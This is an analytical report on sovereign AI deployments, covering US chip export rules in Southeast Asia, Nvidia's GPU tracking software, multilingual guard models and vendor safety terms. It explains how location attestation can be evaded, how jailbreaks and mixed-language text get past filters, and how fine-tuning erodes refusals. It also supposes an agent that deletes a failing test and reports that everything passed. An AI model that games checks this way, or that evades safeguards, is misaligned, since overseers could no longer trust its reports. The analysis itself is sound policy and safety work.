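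Suppose that YTL and Google each want to put a few thousand new Nvidia GPUs in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

| Step | YTL | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the GPUs | The seller needs a licence before shipping | No licence under the five-country control, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| Passing GPUs on to another Malaysian company | Licence | Licence |
| Renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Licence | Licence |
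| Continuing such rentals from before the rule | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Installing Nvidia's location-checking software | Required of foreign neoclouds | Not required |

Google and YTL must both find out who owns their customers, and they face the same limits on renting large clusters to Chinese developers. But Google can plan its hardware imports around a delivery date, while YTL has to wait for a licensing decision in Washington whose timing it cannot predict. Lenders will notice this difference, as will a Malaysian ministry choosing between the two companies.

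A local company could probably avoid the delay by renting its building and power to an American cloud company that brings its own chips. This would keep the site in use, but the arrangement, which is the one used in the Gulf, differs from what Nvidia describes as sovereign AI.

The Qatari telecom company Ooredoo controls Indosat, but the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison acquired a large indirect stake in a 2022 merger, and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. This stake should not make Indosat count as a Chinese company, but the rule requires exporters to examine even indirect Chinese ownership, so a seller would have to explain the stake in its application.

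No decision on a licence under the new rule seems to have become public by early December.

### The case for the rule

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up with buyers who could not buy them directly. It also wants to stop China from renting chips it is not allowed to buy, and argues that large models can support weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks.

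The main public example of both problems is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-east Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips into China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through it to Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At the price Mistral paid, $12 billion would have bought about 200,000 GB300s, almost three times what Washington licensed for Humain and G42 together.

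On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, 17 months after Nvidia cut the company off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to act. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

The Megaspeed case is good evidence that the old rules were too weak, because renting to Chinese customers was largely legal and the alleged smuggling went on at a scale that inspectors should have noticed. It is weaker evidence for a licence requirement covering every local buyer in five countries. BIS gives no case or estimate for Brazil or Indonesia in its summary of the rule. The exclusion for American companies is also a crude way to judge risk, because a state telecom with public customers may be easier to check than a small American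 firm with a subsidiary in Bangkok.

Nvidia had played down smuggling for years. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

### Objections from industry and Malaysia

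Suppliers mostly accept the aim but complain about the extra checks. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia servers from a hub in Malaysia, has customers who had already passed its background checks and now face another round. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, worries about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but said he was all for the extra work if it got products to the right people.

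Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth about $31 billion. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned centres had stopped. BIS did not issue the rule until three days later, so the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders.

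Some of the lost capacity might never have been built anyway. Malaysia counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts, roughly the peak demand of the whole Malaysian peninsula, so the figure must include much unbuilt capacity. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former project manager says that operators reserved electricity far ahead of demand, half of it meant for Chinese clients. The manager thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen".

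Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry later instructed them not to host or serve the seven blacklisted entities. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari has also asked Washington to explain how licensing will work and what services operators may still sell to third parties. Refusing would be risky, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

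Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would let Washington require that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But Malaysia would not stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. These terms concern chips made in Malaysia, whereas the rule's licence requirements for data centres concern chips that Malaysia imports. Anwar was evidently describing a wider trade negotiation, and his position does not change YTL's problem.

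Singapore's public response has been quieter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing the rule.

### Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's compliance program

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove to BIS auditors which GPUs they have and where they are. Nvidia had introduced it a year earlier as an "optional service" for spotting overheating and failing parts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring to qualify as official partners.

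The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on every server. The agent continuously sends Nvidia's cloud service data about each GPU, including its power use, temperature and workload. The service checks that a GPU is genuine through a process called attestation. The chip signs a report on its own software with a secret key built into the hardware, and Nvidia's service verifies the signature and compares the report with a reference copy. Unlike a serial number, the key can't in practice be copied.

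Location is harder to prove. One method is to time a signal's round trip between the chip and a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, 2,500 kilometres away, but not to detect whether a server has moved across the strait from Singapore to Johor Bahru, or from a licensed operator to a blacklisted one nearby.

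Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's neocloud partners expect to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, enough for about 4 million GB300s. Even if every monitored GPU belonged to a neocloud, the tool would cover only 2 or 3% of that number. Voltgrid News reports that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100s and H200s that many regional clouds bought first. Nvidia has given no start date and has not said what happens to an operator that refuses.

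The tool also cannot show who is using a GPU. It therefore helps detect smuggling but hardly helps with remote access, which is the main subject of the November rule and, as in the Gulf, harder to detect. To detect remote access, BIS has to rely on operators' customer records and their willingness to investigate their own paying customers.

The tracking software has limits even against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that a thief can remove the agent from a stolen server and that Nvidia cannot switch the chips off remotely. But a hundred registered GPUs that all stop reporting on the same day would give an inspector a reason to visit, and Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customers' sites.

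Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, and has created a national-security team whose head reports to Huang. The board had set up its own export-control committee on 17 November. Nvidia will apply the remote-access rule worldwide and supports a law to give it a firmer legal basis. Such a law matters because BIS has reversed part of its own advice without new authority from Congress. A bill extending export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate.

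## Content-safety filters for national languages and cultures

Export rules and tracking software limit who can use a GPU. Nvidia also offers governments filters to limit what a chatbot running on it tells people, and since 2025 it has tried to make them work in languages other than English and for local ideas of harm. The filters now do reasonably well in about a dozen widely spoken languages, but the evidence that they work for smaller languages and local taboos is much weaker. The same software can also block criticism of a government as easily as incitement to violence.

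### Where a guard model sits

NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source library for adding filters to a chatbot, can run five types of checks, called rails. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input rails check a user's message before the main model receives it, and output rails check the answer before the user sees it. The other three check the documents a system looks up, the path of the conversation, and any calls to other software. Input and output rails are the most common, and guard models do much of their checking.

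A guard model is a language model, usually a small one. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) describes the company's first multilingual guard model, which has 8 billion parameters. It receives a list of harm categories, the user's message and, if there is one, the chatbot's answer. It labels the message and the answer "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. In a Hindi example, a user asks for an AK-47 for self-defence and the chatbot declines. The guard labels the message unsafe, under "guns and illegal weapons", and the answer safe. The operator's software then blocks the exchange, warns the user or just logs it.

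### Missed harm and wrongful blocking

The guard computes a probability that a message is unsafe, and the operator can choose the threshold at which to block it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent messages. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard blocked. Developers usually report F1, which is low if either of the two is low:

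$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. At a threshold of 0.5, a guard blocks 350 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones. Precision is 350/365, or 96%, recall is 350/500, or 70%, and F1 is 0.81. At a threshold of 0.1, it blocks 450 harmful and 50 harmless messages, and F1 rises to 0.90. Now put the same guard in a public service with 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% are harmful:

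| | Test, 0.5 | Test, 0.1 | Service, 0.5 | Service, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 350 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 700 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 15 | 50 | 2,970 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 96% | 90% | 19% | 8% |
| Recall | 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that two popular guards, from Google and Meta, had their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1 rather than the customary 0.5. But most published tests contain far more harmful messages than real traffic does. In service, the lower threshold wrongly blocks about 35 more messages for each additional harmful one it catches, so a ministry that copied it could end up blocking many ordinary citizens.

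The 3% rate of wrongful blocking in the example is realistic. The model card for NVIDIA's newest guard, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists rates of 0.1% for harmless diagrams, 3% for exam questions with images and 6% for scanned documents. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that forms and similar documents can look like private data, so the guard sometimes blocks them wrongly, which would be a problem for a tax office.

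### How Nvidia built CultureGuard

Nvidia had a large English dataset of safe and unsafe conversations but little in other languages. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, some of whom had also worked on Nvidia's Hindi model, converted it in four steps:

1. **Separate.** A Nemotron model sorts the English examples into general ones and ones tied to a culture. "What steps should I take to rob a house?" is general, while a request for another "Jew joke" is tied to a culture. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a check, agreed with 95% of the decisions.
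2. **Adapt.** Mixtral, a French open-weight model, rewrites the culture-specific examples for the target region, still in English. It changes names, places, festivals and so on. Four models then label the new version, and the team keeps it only if the majority label matches the original one.
3. **Translate.** Google Translate puts everything into the target language. The team chose it partly because, unlike many language models, it does not refuse to translate harmful text.
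4. **Filter.** Software translates each example back into English, and the team discards it if an English guard now gives it a different label. Another model grades the translation, and the team drops the worst.

For India, Mixtral changed the request for a Jewish joke into one for a "Sardar joke", a common kind of joke that mocks Sikhs. Translation alone is not enough, because a Hindi version of the original would train the guard on an insult that few Indians use and leave out the Sardar joke.

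However, the rule in the second step removes examples whose harmfulness depends on the culture. Suppose a harmless joke about an American president becomes a joke about the king of Thailand, where insulting the royal family is a crime. If the labelling models detect the difference, the label changes and the team discards the example. If they miss it, the example stays in the dataset marked safe. Either way, the guard does not learn that the joke is unsafe in Thailand. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of categories may miss harms specific to one culture.

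The process was almost entirely automated. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team checked a small subset by hand. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial edits.

The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. It includes synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The team used the dataset to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The guard's standard instruction lists 23 categories, including violence, self-harm, hate, privacy, fraud, malware and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". NVIDIA's developer blog calls these categories "regionally adapted", but the categories are the same for every region and only the examples differ.

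### What the cultural step added

Joshi and colleagues compared versions of their guard with its English predecessor and with competitors. These are average F1 scores, out of 100, on six multilingual test sets:

| Guard | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 63.9 |
| Nvidia's English guard | 64.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (IBM) | 78.7 |
| PolyGuard (academic) | 83.1 |
| Nvidia, translated data only | 81.7 |
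| Nvidia, with cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| Nvidia, with jailbreaks added | 83.1 |
| Nvidia, with quality filtering (released version) | 84.2 |

Translation alone accounted for more than 17 of the 20 points that Nvidia gained, and cultural adaptation for about one. Even on the culture-specific prompts in Nvidia's own test set, adaptation raised the score only from 93.0 to 94.8. PolyGuard, which relies mainly on translated data, scored 95.1 on those prompts, the same as Nvidia's finished guard. Nvidia led by 8 points at judging answers to such prompts, but that test was made with the same pipeline as Nvidia's training data.

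The public tests may also be too easy for guards trained this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that PolyGuardPrompts, one of the main multilingual tests, is a translation of English data. And the average hides some poor results. On the XSafety test, Nvidia's guard caught 81% of harmful prompts in English but an average of only 49% in six other languages. Competing guards show a similar gap, so the test may partly explain it.

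The ability to recognise general harm carries over well between languages. When Nvidia trained on four languages instead of two, the average F1 for prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.1 to 84.3. Training on twelve added only one more point. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 13 languages and meant to cover 100. This approach can catch bomb-making questions in Finnish with little extra effort, but it cannot teach a model about Finnish taboos that are missing from the training data.

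Nvidia released a newer guard in June 2026. It is based on Google's Gemma 3, has half as many parameters as the 2025 guard, adds Dutch, Italian and Korean, and can check images as well as text. Across seven multilingual tests, it tied with Qwen3Guard, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on prompts and scored 3 points higher on answers. But Qwen3Guard scored higher in every language reported for LinguaSafe, one of those tests. Nvidia has marked its packaged version of the 2025 guard "End of Support", so a government that installed it has to either switch and test again or maintain it alone.

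### Tests in South-east Asian and African languages

Tasawong and colleagues, a team that includes SEA-LION's developer, AI Singapore, tested about two dozen guard models, general models and commercial filters in English and seven South-east Asian languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the material. The team scored each system by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. On general topics, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

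Most guards correctly classified plainly harmful or harmless prompts, even those that mentioned a regional festival or politician. They did far worse on requests for content that breaks a local taboo, such as an article presenting a taboo act as good manners. On this part of the test, the average score was 36 points lower than on general topics. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since this score tends to fall when a test has fewer harmful prompts, and this part had more borderline prompts, which counted as safe. But scores fell by the same amount in English, so the guards lacked knowledge of the culture as well as the language.

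This counts against CultureGuard's method, which mostly swaps names, places and customs. Guards already handle unfamiliar names fairly well. They need examples of what people in a country find harmful, which are hard to get by editing American examples. *SEA-Guard* (2026) criticizes machine translation on the same grounds and presents a guard trained on culturally grounded data in eight languages.

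A national model may help here. Tasawong and colleagues told three general models to consider local norms when judging these requests. SEA-LION improved by 7.3 points in the regional languages, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. The team plausibly credits SEA-LION's training on regional text, but they did not test the same instruction on the ordinary Gemma 3 model that SEA-LION is built on. If the result holds up, it supports local models better than most of the arguments in Nvidia's pitch.

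Results for African languages are worse still. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing would score about 50%. xAI's Grok 3 wrote the test's scenarios and prompts in English and Google translated them, though native speakers checked every stage. The team also found that chatbots often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled, so better language training would remove that accidental protection.

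Neither team names Nvidia's guards among those it tested, so how well the guards handle local taboos and African languages is unknown. Their performance on mixed-language text is also unknown. In their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models behave less safely when a text mixes languages, and that attackers exploit this to get past safeguards. Many Indians mix Hindi and English when they type, but Nvidia reports no separate scores for such text. The only information on dialects is a warning from Singh and colleagues that the newest guard may miss harm in less represented dialects and block too much from some communities.

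### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

A guard backs up the main model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Adapting a model can damage that training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on as few as ten harmful examples could undo much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened it, though less, so a national team could make its model less safe without intending to.

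Nvidia's own models show that the damage can be invisible in English. Joshi and colleagues sent harmful prompts to several open models and measured how often the answer was safe, using their guard as the judge. Both Nvidia models below descend from Llama models that Nvidia compressed and trained further, and the scores are for their ordinary mode, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese |
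|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 96% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| Nemotron Nano 4B (Nvidia) | 97% | 44% | 36% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 93% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| Nemotron Super 49B (Nvidia) | 96% | 93% | 91% | 87% |

The small model looked as safe as Meta's in English but gave unsafe answers to almost two-thirds of the harmful Hindi prompts. The larger model showed no loss of safety. These results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Nvidia also removed parameters and started the small model from a version of Llama without Meta's safety training. They do show that a buyer has to test whether a model refuses harmful prompts in every language it will serve.

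Filters can make up for weak refusals only if they catch most harmful prompts. In Hindi, Nvidia's guard caught 95% of them on one public test and 49% on another. If the small model and the guard failed independently, about 3% of harmful Hindi prompts would get an unsafe answer at the first rate and 33% at the second. Llama 3.1 8B with no filter gave unsafe answers to 9%. The weak model with the filter could therefore be safer than Llama or give unsafe answers almost four times as often, depending on which test is closer to what people type. Checking the answers too would help, but repairing the model is cheaper and more reliable. Azime and colleagues found that fine-tuning on safe and unsafe prompts in several languages, paired with suitable answers, substantially improved safety.

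### Who decides what is harmful

The guard's operator can rewrite the list of harms. The 2025 guard's instruction includes the harm categories, and NVIDIA says these can cover hazards the model was not trained on. For a related guard, NVIDIA invites customers to "bring their own safety policy", and the newest guard accepts a policy written in ordinary sentences. In a sample policy, NVIDIA instructs the guard to judge prompts "ignoring any previous policies you know about". In its introduction to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA gives "not talking about politics" as its first example of what a rail can do.

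This flexibility makes sense because a prosecutor's office needs a chatbot that can discuss murder, while a school may not want one. Countries also set different legal limits on speech, and an elected parliament has a better claim to set them than an American chip company. Nvidia's default list also isn't neutral, since it includes profanity and anything "Immoral/Unethical".

The software handles a rule against incitement and a rule against criticising the president in the same way, so a government that wanted to suppress criticism would only need to change a sentence in its rules. Tasawong and colleagues note that in Thailand insulting the royal family has legal consequences but criticising it is not illegal, and their own annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe. The three models they examined nevertheless scored most borderline texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful.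 A Thai ministry that set a guard to block only illegal insults would therefore probably block some lawful criticism as well.

Censorship by filter is harder to notice than a newspaper ban because the user gets a polite refusal and cannot tell whether the model, the policy or a low filter threshold caused it. A government can change a chatbot's answer about a territorial dispute, such as the one over Dokdo, just as quietly. The risk is greatest when a national assistant serves the general public, and smaller when a ministry limits its own help desk to passport questions.

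A government that wants to be trusted with such a filter could publish the policy and the threshold, let users appeal, and have outsiders measure how often the filter blocks lawful political speech. Nvidia's published figures do not measure this rate. Its three tests of wrongful blocking on images use exam questions, scanned documents and diagrams.

### Dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

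A filter does not change what the underlying model can do. Nvidia's list of categories covers malware and illegal weapons but has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons. A small guard model may also not recognise a dangerous step in an expert's laboratory protocol, and a user can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. If a country publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes separate tests, preferably before release.

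Guards are also poorly suited to catching a model's own misbehaviour. If an AI agent working for a ministry deleted a failing software test and reported that everything passed, a content filter would probably label the report safe, because nothing in it is violent, hateful or obscene. An execution rail could block the deletion, but only if the operator had already forbidden it.

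## Safety terms in vendor offers: Nvidia compared with OpenAI for Countries

A government that runs a Nemotron model behind Nvidia's filters can rewrite or remove them, and Nvidia may never find out. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, helps a country get data centres and a local version of the chatbot, but keeps the model's weights and some say over how people use the model. Its published safety terms are much stricter than Nvidia's, but most are promises, and outsiders cannot check whether the contracts contain them.

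### What OpenAI for Countries offers

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025). It offered governments help building data centres in their own countries, a ChatGPT customised for their citizens, and a national start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. In return, a partner country would invest in the wider Stargate project "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI's first goal was ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that the company also presented the programme as a way to counter China's influence.

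The partnerships since then range from a gigawatt of computing to a training course. The largest, Stargate UAE, came with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI announced Stargate sites in Norway and the United Kingdom later in 2025. In January 2026 it added an education programme, starting with Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates (OpenAI, 2026).

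Chile joined OpenAI for Countries on 17 November 2026 with a memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups. The memorandum is non-binding and sets no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Britain's memorandum of July 2025 is not legally binding either. The number of partner countries is therefore a poor measure of how much any of them has agreed to.

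The US government has a formal place in OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI said at the launch that it would work "in coordination with the US government", and the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner", supports the Chilean agreement. Sherwood News objected that Washington would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" project. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Nvidia's chip sales, and OpenAI is at least open about Washington's role.

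### What a local ChatGPT may change

Many governments want a chatbot that follows local law and custom. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how far the company will adapt its models to meet that demand. The limits come from its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which OpenAI trains them to follow.

| A localised ChatGPT may | It may not |
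|---|---|
| Use the local language, accent and tone | Change the substance or balance of facts |
| Follow a local school curriculum, as in a pilot with Estonian students | Enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance |
| Leave out content that local law forbids, if each answer tells the user what kind of information is missing and why | Leave content out silently |
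| Add information, if it labels the addition | Help with large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or erode participation in civic life |

Under these rules, a Korean version could discuss Dokdo in Korean but would still have to mention that Japan claims the islets. With Nvidia's filters, the operator alone decides whether the model mentions the claim.

The rule on facts and the rule on legal omissions are hard to reconcile. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT fitted to the Emirates' dialect, culture and law. If local law forbids some criticism of the rulers and the chatbot leaves it out, the balance of facts has changed, even if a notice appears beside the answer. The notice is still useful, because a reader who knows something is missing can look for it elsewhere.

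OpenAI's promises about balance and omissions cover only products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They do not cover a ministry's own assistant built on OpenAI's models. That assistant is still subject to the bans on severe harms and to OpenAI's general usage policies, which are part of its contracts with ordinary customers. The October 2025 version of these policies bans weapons development and election interference, among other things, and requires OpenAI's approval for national-security work.

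### Who can touch OpenAI's models

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI added a short statement on security with three main commitments:

1. It protects its models with several layers of security, including protections built into the hardware, and strengthens them as the models become more capable.
2. Nobody gets access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and it monitors those who have access.
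3. It assesses the risk of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for "certain deployment environments".

A host country can therefore own the building, the power supply and even the GPUs without being able to copy the model that runs on them. The third commitment also means a country might not get OpenAI's newest model at its own site. This is sensible for safety, because a stolen copy of a frontier model would have no restrictions. But it is a serious limitation for a government that paid for the site to have the best AI at home, and OpenAI alone decides when to apply it.

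OpenAI's principles for national-security and law-enforcement partnerships are more detailed. They don't name OpenAI for Countries, but they are the best guide to how the company would treat a partner's police or army. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions or uses of force without proper human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or public oversight. If a partner repeatedly breaks the principles, OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership". For high-risk work, it expects oversight by public officials, with audit logs and misuse-detection software added where necessary.

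The ban on surveillance is narrower than it looks because OpenAI defines the practice partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, and a government without an independent parliament or courts can authorise almost anything. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying it will also consider a partner's human-rights record and legal safeguards, and that being an American ally is not enough. Yet its first Stargate partner abroad was the Emirates, a monarchy, even though the launch announcement had listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its democratic principles. Sherwood News also noted this tension.

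OpenAI can also change the principles. It describes them as an "evolution" of its approach and expects them to develop through individual cases, somewhat like common law. It promises to share those precedents inside the company, but not with the public.

### What Nemotron's licences require

Nvidia's conditions differ for chips and models. The conditions on chips mostly concern who receives the hardware and where it goes. They work through export licences and, for neoclouds outside the United States, Fleet Intelligence. The conditions on models are in the licences, which Nvidia has loosened considerably.

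The older NVIDIA Open Model License (24 October 2025 version) automatically ended a user's right to use the model if they disabled or weakened one of its guardrails without a "substantially similar" replacement suited to the use. Users also had to follow Nvidia's separate "Trustworthy AI" terms. In December 2025, NVIDIA left both conditions out of a new licence for Nemotron, which is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. An agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which also handles images, sound and video, has nearly the same terms.

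Nvidia licenses the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, under OpenMDW-1.1, according to its download page. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wrote this licence for AI models in general. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted it to the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, and reported that Nvidia already used it for 19 models.

| | NVIDIA Open Model License (October 2025) | Nemotron Open Model License (December 2025) | OpenMDW-1.1 (2026) |
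|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models | Earlier generations | Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra and the 3.5 models |
| Removing guardrails | Ends the licence, unless the user adds a similar one | No clause | No clause |
| Prohibited uses | Those in the "Trustworthy AI" terms | None | None |
| Suing over patents or copyright in the model | Ends the licence | Ends the licence | Ends the licence, unless the other side sued first |
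| Export and sanctions law | User must comply | User must comply | No clause, though the law still applies |
| Courts | California courts, Delaware law | California courts, Delaware law | None named |

Dropping the guardrail clause probably loses little in practice. Nvidia could rarely have discovered that a ministry had removed a filter on the ministry's own machines, and the old clause let the user decide what counted as suitable for the task. But the clause gave Nvidia legal grounds to act if a journalist or whistleblower exposed an abuse. Under the current licence, a government could use Ultra to identify dissidents and Nvidia would have no contractual grounds to object.

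Buyers gain legal security from the change, but less than they might expect from a licence called "open". Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who reviewed OpenMDW-1.1 for the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, thinks it is unsafe for users. The licence grants rights "subject to your compliance" and makes the user responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, which nobody could do for trillions of tokens of web text. Chestek writes in *For Approval* that a licensee could lose its whole business for failing at this impossible task. The risk seems remote for a ministry, but government lawyers should ask Nvidia to rule it out in writing.

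Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page from August 2026, describes two more practical problems. The first is that the downloads for Nano, Super and Ultra contain only a link to the licence. The licence text can therefore change while the model's files stay the same, so a government should save a dated copy of it. The second problem affects countries that want to train their own weights on Nvidia's data. The main pretraining datasets come under a separate agreement that forbids sharing them. Nvidia can end that agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the user must delete every copy within 14 days. Nvidia's fine-tuning data is mostly free to reuse.

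A developer that trains a model from scratch on this data, as Naver plans to do, would own the weights outright but could lose the right to use some of the training text. It would then struggle to repeat the training or let outsiders examine it. Nvidia therefore has more legal power over independently trained models than over copies of its own models.

Nvidia's newest safety filter has more use restrictions than its most capable language model. The filter is built on Gemma 3, so both the OpenMDW-1.1 license and Google's list of prohibited uses apply to it.

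### The air-gapped systems sold with Palantir

On 30 June 2026 Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, introduced a system for US agencies built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. It runs in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to unsecured networks. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep ownership of the resulting weights.

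The customers are American, but many other governments say they want this kind of design. NVIDIA says in *Open Models, Closed Environments* that the design keeps "data, models and auditability under customer control". Palantir's software controls which data each user or program may see and records what happens. An agency can use new data and feedback from daily work to keep improving its model.

Most of the safety measures in OpenAI's offer would not work here because Nvidia cannot see prompts, run a misuse detector or cut off access. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in Nemotron, Nvidia can publish a corrected version, but the agency has to install it and repeat its own training. Nvidia can end its paid support (list price $4,500 per GPU per year), but the model would keep running.

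Nvidia argues that open models are safer because independent researchers can find vulnerabilities and biases that one organisation would miss. This is a good argument for the public version of Nemotron, but it doesn't cover an agency's customised version, which outsiders cannot download. The agency's training also changes the model and can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so outside researchers' findings about the public version may no longer apply.

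An inspector general or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could still check such a system by reading its audit records, and would probably learn more than a foreign vendor could from outside. But the agency controls the records, so this works only if the law gives the inspector or committee a right to see them.

In September, Nvidia and Palantir began selling companies a related product for managing supply chains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack*, points out that "sovereign" in this product means the customer controls its data, but not the models, software or chips. That description is too harsh on one point for the government systems, because an agency that holds the weights under an irrevocable licence does control its current model.

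### The two offers compared

In the table, "stated" means the vendor has announced a term without publishing a contract or mechanism that enforces it. "Law" means the US government imposes the term.

| | OpenAI for Countries | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | OpenAI chooses partners in coordination with Washington (stated) | Export rules decide who may buy chips (law); anyone can download Nemotron |
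| Chip location | Data centres in partner countries, under OpenAI's physical-security rules (stated) | Export rules (law); Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds (technical, with no start date) |
| Weight security | OpenAI keeps the weights behind hardware protections (technical, but outsiders cannot check) | None for published weights |
| Use restrictions | Red lines (stated, and partly technical through training); general usage policies (contractual) | None in OpenMDW-1.1; Google's prohibited uses for the newest filter (contractual) |
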